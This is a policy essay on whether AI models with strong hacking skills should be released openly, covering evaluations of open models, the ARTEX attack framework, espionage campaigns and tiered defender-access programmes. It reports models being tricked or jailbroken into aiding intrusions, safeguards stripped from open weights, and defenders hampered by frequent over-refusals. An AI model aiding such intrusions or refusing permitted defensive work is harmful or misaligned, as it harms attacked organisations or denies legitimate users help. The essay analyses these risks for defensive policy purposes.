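Researchers are trying to build safeguards that would keep working after a model is downloaded, for example by making it resistant to tampering or erasing selected knowledge from it. Critics say these methods either weaken useful skills or fail under attack, though Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss them. De Gregorio suggests publishing the core of a model while keeping the parts most useful for attacks under stricter control, which he admits would be technically hard.

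### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer that regrets a release can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can upload it again.

The hacking program ARTEX shows how little withdrawing code can achieve. ARTEX is a separate program that gives a model hacking tools, splits an intrusion into tasks and hands them to several agents. Its developer took the code offline on 8 October 2026 after reports of abuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Nine days later, a Chinese-linked espionage group began using it against more than 200 organisations. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that copies kept circulating, along with adapted versions and a commercial edition. By early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX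 consoles on the public internet, although honest security testers may run some.

A simple calculation shows the value of keeping a decision reversible. Suppose a developer thinks publication has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm. Publishing today is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units on average. Suppose also that three months of tests would reveal which case is true, but the delay would reduce the benefit by one unit. A developer that waits, and publishes only if the tests show that publication would do good, can expect 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 units.

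If the developer learns nothing during the three-month wait and publishes anyway, the expected value falls to 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30 = 1.2, which is worse than publishing today. Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something or defenders use the time.

A remote off switch would let a supplier partly reverse the release of a downloadable model, as it can with a hosted one. But many honest users choose a downloadable model because no supplier can shut the model down.

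### How far open models trail closed ones

Releasing an open-weight model adds less to what the strongest attackers could do if the model is much weaker than the best closed models, whose weights stay private. AISI measured the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding the closed model that performed about as well as the open one and comparing their release dates.

AISI tested the models on 70 narrow tasks in skills such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also ran the models on several simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", on which each model had ten runs of up to 100 million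 tokens each.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

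AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, better than DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which fell short on the network test of a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even then. The apparent narrowing also relies on internal tests from 2025 that AISI has described only briefly.

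GLM-5.2 matched its closed counterparts at all four levels of difficulty. On the network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

The open models were also cheaper. The cost per task below covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so costs aren't comparable between the two pairs.

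| Pair | Network run of 100 million tokens | Narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $1.19 | $0.28 |

One network run with Opus 4.5 costs as much as 71 with V4-Pro, but the extra runs are little use to an attacker if they all stop at the same step. On tasks V4-Pro can do reliably, it costs about 1/45 as much as Opus 4.5, which matters to an attacker trying a simple attack on thousands of small firms. These comparisons use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other companies, so actual costs could differ.

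AISI thinks its figures slightly underestimate the open models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. It also puts less weight on the network results, since it has far fewer networks than tasks. It declined to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### A short lag and a wide gap

Later that month, AISI and its US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a stronger open model, Kimi K3, and reported what looks like the opposite result. They found K3 "significantly below" the best American models at hacking. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, had released K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and published the weights soon afterwards.

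The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any command on the target. K3 never reached that stage, while the best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports overall scores of 32.2% for K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models.

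The two findings are compatible because the same lag in months produces a larger gap in skill when models improve faster. The best closed models had been improving faster that spring. On "The Last Ones", Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, Mythos Preview 22 in April, and the best American models 28.5 by July. K3 averaged 17, which put it 11.5 steps behind the best models and about level with Opus 4.6, a model roughly five months older.

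K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, three months earlier. The lag on this one network is therefore three months if measured by a single success, or five if measured by the average result.

Exploit development may be an exception. Neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 could achieve code execution on any of the flaws, and the evaluation doesn't show how old a closed model would have to be to fail too. AISI's 70 tasks are weaker evidence about such skills, since 43 of them are at the two easiest levels.

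The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could explain K3's unevenness. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of advanced hacking. If this explanation is right, the safeguards on hosted models also slow the spread of hacking skill to open ones. But the accusation is unproven, and the explanation is The Decoder's own hypothesis.

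A second evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found similarly mixed results. K3 was far more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks and recovered from failed approaches. It made progress on Irregular's hardest set but solved nothing in it.

The joint evaluation makes the gap between K3 and the American models look wider than it is for a criminal. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which customers can't do. A criminal has to choose between K3, which attempted the attacks without objection, and a stronger model that will often refuse and may get him reported. The two bodies also describe their work as preliminary. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking skill comes from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models.

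### What one more open model adds

Attackers already have several open-weight models to choose from. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging a release by its marginal risk. Under this framework, an assessor describes a specific threat, estimates how serious it already is without open models, and examines how well existing defences cope. The assessor then gathers evidence of what open models add, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

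Suppose attackers would do 100 units of damage a year with no open models, 130 with the best one now available, and 134 once a new one comes out. The marginal risk of the new release is 4 units, so it would be wrong to blame its developer for all 34. The benefit should be measured the same way, though people often forget this. A hospital that can already download a model almost as good gains little from the new one, so a developer can't claim a small marginal risk and a large marginal benefit from the same small improvement.

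The method can still approve a series of releases that together do a lot of harm. If ten developers each add 4 units of harm, the total is 40, but each can truthfully say that its own model changed very little. The method also gives rivals an excuse to publish. If two developers have equally strong unpublished models, the first to be published would add 30 units of harm and the second almost none. Each developer can argue that the other will publish anyway, and if both believe it, the harm happens although neither thinks it caused any.

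Much therefore depends on which models are used as the baseline. In its announcement of a model that came after K3, quoted by The Indian Express, Moonshot said that it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed models, this rule allows a great deal, because K3 was the best open model at hacking that AISI and CAISI had tested and was still far behind the closed ones.

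Test scores can also be a poor predictor of which models attackers will use. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a model of that size needs a lot of expensive hardware. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, had recorded no incident involving K3 and believed that hackers found it too expensive to run. The hackers preferred DeepSeek, and NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* attributes this preference to DeepSeek's low cost and weak safeguards. An FBI alert of 13 November 2026 gives similar reasons for the popularity of DeepSeek's "Flash" models among ARTEX users. A cheap, moderately capable model might therefore add more risk than a more capable one that few people can afford to run, at least until hardware gets cheaper.

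The baseline should also include hosted models, since some attackers use them through other people's accounts. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon caught ARTEX agents stealing access keys for AI services. The agents then used the stolen keys to get the computing they needed to steal more keys.

### The gpt-oss tests

OpenAI ran an early marginal-risk test on gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. It delayed the release for extra safety work and trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. The hacking exercises required the model to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's paper on the tests reports that these copies still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level.

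OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than other models people could already use, and published it.

This was a sensible test for a model that anyone could alter. Testing the original version would have measured refusals that attackers could remove, and hundreds of versions without those refusals appeared after the release. The AISI and CAISI tests of 2026 were less demanding in this respect because the testers used the open models mostly unmodified. A group that trained them further for hacking might get better results.

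Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing, by its own rules and without outside oversight. The first objection is serious because a developer can't use a comparison with the models of August 2025 to judge what is safe to publish a year later, when both the tools and the defences have changed. The comparison can also go out of date for models that are already public, because people keep finding better ways to use them. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar strength within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

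### Two espionage campaigns

In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign it had detected on its own service that September. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had tricked Claude into helping attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The company banned accounts and warned victims during an investigation that lasted about ten days.

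The second campaign used ARTEX, mostly with a DeepSeek model. The security company CrowdStrike attributes the campaign to a Chinese-linked group it calls Vapor Panda. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that a single ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, starting on 17 October 2026. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American makers of semiconductors and weapons.

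| | Anthropic's case | CrowdStrike's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude, on Anthropic's service | Mostly DeepSeek, plus a second commercial model |
| Who found the campaign | The model's provider | A security company |
| Targets | About 30 | More than 200 |
| Break-ins | A few | 9 confirmed; about 140 on a looser standard |
| What the finder could do | Ban accounts and warn victims | Warn victims and publish signs of the attack |

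The looser figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers had got in. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) takes the figure from the company's remarks to the news site CyberScoop.

DeepSeek offers its models both as downloads and through a paid hosted service, and nobody has established which the group used, so this case is not a clear test of hosted models against downloaded ones. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports only that the group may have cut its costs by running models itself. If it used DeepSeek's service, somebody could in principle have monitored the requests.

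In one intrusion, the agents that planned the attacks read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost about $17 at the price AISI used for V4-Pro, compared with $1,190 for Opus. The estimate is rough because AISI's runs may have had a different mix of reading and writing and because the group's exact model is unknown. Still, it suggests that an attacker using DeepSeek may not need to run it privately to keep costs down.

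The clearest difference is what happened after detection. Anthropic could see the attackers' instructions to the model for all their targets in one place, and could shut the accounts. CrowdStrike published its report on 29 October, only twelve days after the group started, and had recovered transcripts of the operator's instructions in Chinese. But it had no account to close, and CyberScoop described the campaign as still active.

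Without a provider watching, detection falls mostly to the victims and the security companies they hire. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says organisations can still catch these attacks if they can see what is happening on their systems and monitor them around the clock. A clinic with one part-time technician can't do that. In one transcript, the operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's sensor.

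Providers of hosted models also miss some misuse. The attackers Anthropic stopped had already broken into several organisations. NDTV also reports that a group used Claude Code inside the systems of a Taiwanese technology company, and that a seller of hacking tools consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Nobody knows how many cases providers have failed to notice.

We can't tell from either campaign how much harm the model added. CrowdStrike's *Vapor Panda* dates the group's discovery to February 2021, when the group was exploiting flaws in Microsoft's email servers, long before these models existed. Most of the group's methods in October were familiar. To attack a Greek government body, it used keys from a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, and the owners had probably never changed those keys. The group would surely have attacked some of these targets without AI.

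There is some evidence that the attacker couldn't have hit so many targets at once without AI agents. Meyers said that a human at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while the ARTEX agents could exceed 1,500. TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so other causes could explain part of the rise. It also counts attacks without measuring their damage, and the theft of a directory of diplomats' addresses may do far more or far less damage than another break-in.

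Judging net harm would also require counting the benefits of open-weight models, such as Hugging Face's use of them to fend off OpenAI's agents. The difference between 30 targets and 200 doesn't show that open models are worse, because the tools improved during the year in between.

### Taking hacking out of the training data

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can still decide what the model learns. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, which it announced shortly after China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. During development, Moonshot noticed that hacking material had got into the general training data and into the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and reward. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed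 this material from both and kept the ordinary coding skills.

On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0% and a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. The filtered model failed twice as often, but it still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified these numbers, and the results may differ on harder targets, where a missing skill could stop an attack completely.

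The limited effect isn't surprising, because noticing the missing check on the clinic's website takes ordinary programming skill, whether the aim is to repair the site or to steal records from it. A model that reads unfamiliar code well, tests its guesses and learns from error messages has most of what it needs to find such a flaw, even if it has never seen a document about hacking. Moonshot could remove much more of this ability only by making the model worse at programming, one of the main things customers want it for.

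Filtering probably works best on specialised knowledge that ordinary programming doesn't teach, such as how to turn a memory error into control of a browser. K3 lacked these skills on ExploitBench. A filter that keeps them out of open models could be worth having, even though it would do little against someone exploiting simple mistakes on thousands of neglected websites.

Filtering also hurts defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect old software that gets little attention, but its test measures both this skill and the ability to exploit the flaws a model finds. Because the test combines them in a single score, we can't tell whether the filtered model became worse at finding flaws, exploiting them, or both. A model that could still find flaws but struggled to write exploits would be much more useful to a hospital than one that had lost both skills equally.

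Other Chinese developers have made similar choices. Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg in November 2026, report that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest full Qwen model. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, calls filtering a good but imperfect balance of cost and effectiveness. People who download a filtered model can try to restore what the developer took out, and much of the missing material is public. Moonshot's two scores measure the model as released. Under the standard OpenAI used for gpt-oss, Moonshot would also need to score the model after a skilled team had tried to restore the missing knowledge.

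## Giving defenders access first

In a defender-first release, the developer of a model like Mythos Preview gives selected defenders access for a period before anyone else. This is an alternative to both publishing the model and withholding it entirely. The argument for limiting open release depends on something like this working, because its sixth premise holds that a narrower form of access would keep most of the benefit to defenders without letting attackers use the model.

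### What a head start buys

A head start helps only if defenders use it to install protection before attackers get an equivalent model. Suppose a browser maker and the supplier of a clinic's records system both get a new model on 1 January, and attackers get an equally good one on 1 July. Each company finds a serious flaw in its software within days. The browser updates itself, so its users have the fix by March. The supplier ships its fix in April, but the clinic's part-time technician doesn't install it until September, after attackers have their model.

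By July the browser's users are safe from that flaw, but the clinic is then exposed for two months. The head start helped, since the clinic would have been exposed for eight months if the supplier had also had to wait until July. But a gang needs only one night, and it may not have to wait for the new model, because the supplier's April fix shows where the flaw is.

Security researchers have long used a similar delay for individual flaws. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw privately tells the software's maker and withholds the details from the public for a set period, often 90 days, so that the maker can ship a fix first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on how AI developers could favour defenders, suggests that developers could copy this practice by agreeing to give major software makers 90 days with a new model to search their own systems for flaws.

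A researcher who reports one flaw knows what needs fixing and who can fix it, and largely controls when the details become public. A model, however, can expose thousands of flaws in code belonging to people who have never heard of the early-access programme, and the time available to fix them depends on how soon rival developers build a similar model or someone steals this one. Ninety days also looks short, because nearly seven months after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, most of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch.

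The best-known precedent for holding back a model is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI developed. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released the smallest version in February 2019 and the largest in November. The delay gave researchers time to study the risk, but people had no patch they could install against fake news. The case for delay is stronger for software flaws, because defenders can fix them.

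### Matching access to the model and the defender

*Asymmetry by Design* proposes differential access, which means shaping who can use a model's hacking skills so that defenders gain an advantage. It describes three approaches that a developer can combine.

| Approach | Suited to | Who gets in | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk skills, such as those of models already freely available | Everyone, perhaps through open weights, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
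| Manage Access | Medium- and higher-risk skills | Vetted users, in tiers | Heavy administration, which slows honest users |
| Deny by Default | Skills that would give a small criminal group the power of a state | A few defenders, or only the developer and governments | Other defenders fall behind any state or thief with a similar model |

To decide how to grant access, a developer first grades the model's cyber skill from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced state). A model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. The developer then picks a specific goal. Reducing flaws in open-source software could justify access for almost anyone, whereas searching existing code for flaws would favor security researchers. The developer also grades the candidates on maturity, meaning how securely and competently they could use the model, and on criticality, meaning how much others depend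 on them.

Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are first in line for access because they are both very important and highly skilled. Many power and water companies are just as important but lack staff who could run such a model. Independent researchers have the skill, but there are too many of them for a developer to oversee easily, and they would be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities jumped.

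The grading is less exact than it looks because it uses a capability score as a proxy for real-world risk. *Asymmetry by Design* concedes that developers can hardly justify a particular level of access without much better threat models.

The maturity test also favours the organisations that need help least. The proposed remedy is to reach a water company through the firms that build and monitor its systems, which makes sense for the same reason that a clinic gains more from its supplier's access than from its own. It also matters which tool a defender gets. A model that finds flaws in code would have been the wrong tool against the five infrastructure attacks or campaigns from 2015 to 2021 that the report reviews. The report attributes all of them wholly or mostly to misconfiguration, meaning mistakes in how systems were set up. Colonial Pipeline's remote login, for example, had no second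 check on identity.

Developers could keep the most dangerous models private and offer a service in which they attack a client's systems as a hostile state might, then report the flaws they find. The client would have to give the developer access to sensitive systems. If an intelligence agency took part, the client might also fear that the agency would withhold some of the flaws for its own use.

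### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start on patching software flaws. By then its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw. The maintainers had patched both flaws before the announcement.

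Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could scan their own code and open-source code. They agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

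Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash, which, unlike the credits, can pay maintainers for their time. Of that, $2.5 million went to two open-source security groups through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

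On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

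Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, Glasswing had reached about one in a thousand of them.

Anthropic later moved away from a hand-picked list. In August it offered the security skills of the newer Mythos 5 through its own and other companies' security products, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported. On 6 October it opened a three-tier programme that security professionals can apply to join, and said Glasswing's members would move into the top tier.

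### Whether rivals caught up on schedule

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June 2026, it predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. That period runs from December 2026 to June 2027, so it has only just begun.

Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months was too long for hosted models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview in the spring, and OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra by September. Anthropic itself put Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, on general sale a week after making the forecast.

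The warning about models without safeguards matters more to defenders, but on the evidence so far it hasn't come true. Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking that AISI and its American counterpart had tested by July, but on average it got less far in "The Last Ones" than Mythos Preview had in April. If the NCSC's Peter Haigh is right that open models will match Astra during 2027, one will presumably match April's Mythos Preview sooner.

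One rival has clearly caught up, but there is little evidence yet that "many" have. Defenders with Mythos Preview have had a lead of about eight months over attackers who rely on downloaded models. Their lead has been shorter or nonexistent over attackers who can jailbreak a stronger hosted model.

A new model can also give defenders a new head start when the previous one ends. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in November and rated it Critical. In a test on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, it built working exploits for 948 flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). But each new head start brings more flaws to repair, and reports differ on whether these repairs were finished. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches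 and that other fixes were still in progress. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing CyberScoop, reports that the owners had patched everything.

### One capability behind two doors

OpenAI sorts users by how much it trusts them. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Cyber to users who passed identity checks, according to CyberScoop. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access to GPT-5.5 and showed how the same request is handled at different levels.

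The request was for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The public version of GPT-5.5 declined and offered a safer alternative, such as a program that checks whether a site has the flaw. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure, built the attack on the live target.

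The versions differ because the developer can relax the classifiers on its servers for one approved account, but has to train a separate version to change the model's own refusals. In August OpenAI based two tiers of its Daybreak programme on this distinction. Daybreak Blue removes the server-level blocks, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the two tiers on requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits.

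| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure the models' willingness more than their skill. OpenAI did not intend the first GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. An update in June scored 85.6% at reproducing known flaws, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). On a harder exploit test in August, GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limits. The public was using a model of roughly the same ability but could not access most of its advanced hacking capabilities.

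That has changed somewhat with GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI says beats Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Access has also narrowed. OpenAI keeps Astra's standard safeguards in place for Blue users and relaxes them only for Red users. If Astra refuses a Blue user's request, the user can switch to GPT-6 Sol, which has lighter restrictions. Red users need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. In one test of remote attacks, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all.

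Anthropic takes a different approach with Fable 5, which passes some blocked security and biology questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while approved users get Mythos 5. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research group, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch and that some legitimate security work would also go to the older model.

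Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into frequent refusals by August. Some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards stripped out. They have a point about writing exploits, because a stronger model is less useful than a weaker one if it refuses the task. The complaint is less convincing for reviewing code or checking patches, where Blue relaxes the safeguards on several strong models.

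Attackers can also look for ways around the division, because the public model still contains the restricted skill. For the same reason, the division would fail if the developer published the weights.

### Telling a defender from an attacker

A legitimate security tester and a criminal may ask a model for the same exploit, so developers also consider who is asking, as Anthropic does with its *Cyber Verification Program*.

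| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test break-ins and exploit writing | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

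An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a published flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for a year, have two certified testers and provide a redacted document from a recent job. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, and doesn't let them apply for Daybreak Red.

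Such checks can establish who applicants are, whether they have the right skills and whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong, but they reveal much less about what applicants intend. A skilled tester with a clean record who plans to sell access to a client's network would pass most of these checks.

Stricter vetting also keeps out more honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1% are criminals. A check that stops nine criminals in ten and wrongly rejects one honest applicant in ten lets in 10 criminals and turns away 990 defenders. A stricter check that lets in only one criminal but rejects four honest applicants in ten turns away 3,960 defenders. The better choice depends on how much damage one criminal could do with the model, and it changes as models improve.

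After approval, developers rely on monitoring. Anthropic keeps data on most use under its programme to look for abuse. But a company searching for its own weaknesses has good reason not to want another company to store a list of them. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests encryption methods that would let a developer look for suspicious patterns without reading the data itself. It also warns that developers have a commercial incentive to monitor less than their competitors, because customers value privacy.

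### Who gets left out

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, objects in *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) that this kind of access leaves out most of the world. It argues that most governments, central banks and other organisations could come to depend on American firms for their security, and would lack the information to prepare for a crisis because they couldn't find out for themselves what the models can do.

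The article appeared the day after Anthropic announced its June expansion, but its count of 12 partners and just over 40 other organisations doesn't include the 150 new ones. It mentions that the EU and the UK's AISI had received or been offered access. The expansion weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because most governments still lacked access.

How much an outsider loses depends on whose software it runs. A central bank in an excluded country still gets Microsoft's repairs to Windows, but it gets no help with payment software that its own staff wrote or with software from a supplier that isn't in any programme. It could also become less safe than before, because attackers can study partners' patches to find flaws in machines that nobody has updated, and a gang that finds the partners harder to rob may turn to everyone else.

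Chatham House doubts that siding with the United States or China would solve the problem, because an ally has no guarantee of getting the newest model in an emergency. It would prefer middle powers to share warnings, set up cross-border response teams, and bargain with AI companies as a group. Those measures would help them handle a crisis, but not find flaws in the central bank's payment software.

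Anthropic replied in June that it wanted to release Mythos-level skills to everyone but couldn't yet do so safely, because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards that were strong and precise enough. This seems inconsistent with the release of Fable 5 a week later, unless the broad blocks on that model count as strong but not yet precise. OpenAI says it wants to give trusted defenders everywhere access to its models. It says Daybreak includes "thousands" of security professionals, and it has announced a $1 billion initiative to support those who protect systems such as electricity and water.

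Open applications partly answer the objection. A small clinic can now apply for Defense Access without being on a list of essential companies. It still has to rotate its access keys every week, and from 15 December it will need logins that resist phishing, which is a lot of work for a clinic with one part-time technician. Going through an outside security firm is more realistic. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude for clients, provided the clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

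Foreign governments have more reason to remain dissatisfied. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Anthropic's top tier, so a foreign ministry that wants this access to test its country's power grid has to satisfy both.

### What recipients can leak

An attacker can steal access from any organisation that has it. If each organisation has a 1% chance a year of losing control of an account, and the risks are independent, a programme with 12 members has an 11% annual chance of at least one theft. With 50 members the chance is 39%, and with 200 it is 87%. The 1% figure is invented, but a programme as large as Glasswing has to be able to survive a theft.

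A stolen account on a hosted model does limited damage if the developer notices, because the developer can close it. A stolen list of unpatched flaws is worse, because no one can take back what the thief has read. The US National Security Agency used an exploit called EternalBlue from at least 2012 and was still keeping the flaw secret when it lost control of the tool. WannaCry used the same exploit in 2017. Most companies are likely to be far less careful than the agency was, but a defender with a fix to ship has no reason to keep a flaw secret for years, as the agency did.

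Security companies and software suppliers are the most useful recipients of early access, but they are also among the most attractive targets for attackers. *Asymmetry by Design* reports that intruders in the SolarWinds case hid malicious code in one supplier's routine update, which led to breaches at 18,000 organisations. Developers try to limit the danger with hardware keys, caps on the number of users and rules that restrict access to approved systems. These measures do more to secure an account than to secure the output it has already produced.

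### Who profits and who decides

Access is valuable to a security company even if the company never uses it to find a flaw. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that competitive advantage in the industry now depends partly on access to models. Selective access also suits the developers, who can sell their models' strongest capabilities while keeping them from the general public.

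Investors had reacted to Mythos before Glasswing began. In March, Anthropic accidentally made public a draft post that described Mythos as far ahead of other models at hacking. Shares in seven security companies then fell 5% to 11%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its...*. Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became named Glasswing launch partners the following month.

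Some advantage for partners is hard to avoid, because a supplier with many customers is the kind of defender that should get access first. The advantage is harder to justify when two similar suppliers apply and only one gets access. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends letting an independent body accredit defenders, partly because an applicant may compete with the developer. It also suggests protecting companies that cooperate on defence from some antitrust claims, but only in ways that don't entrench the largest firms.

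The developers' best reply is that they now publish criteria. OpenAI states that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access to Daybreak, and Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it also suggested that an independent body might eventually be the ideal organization to run such work.

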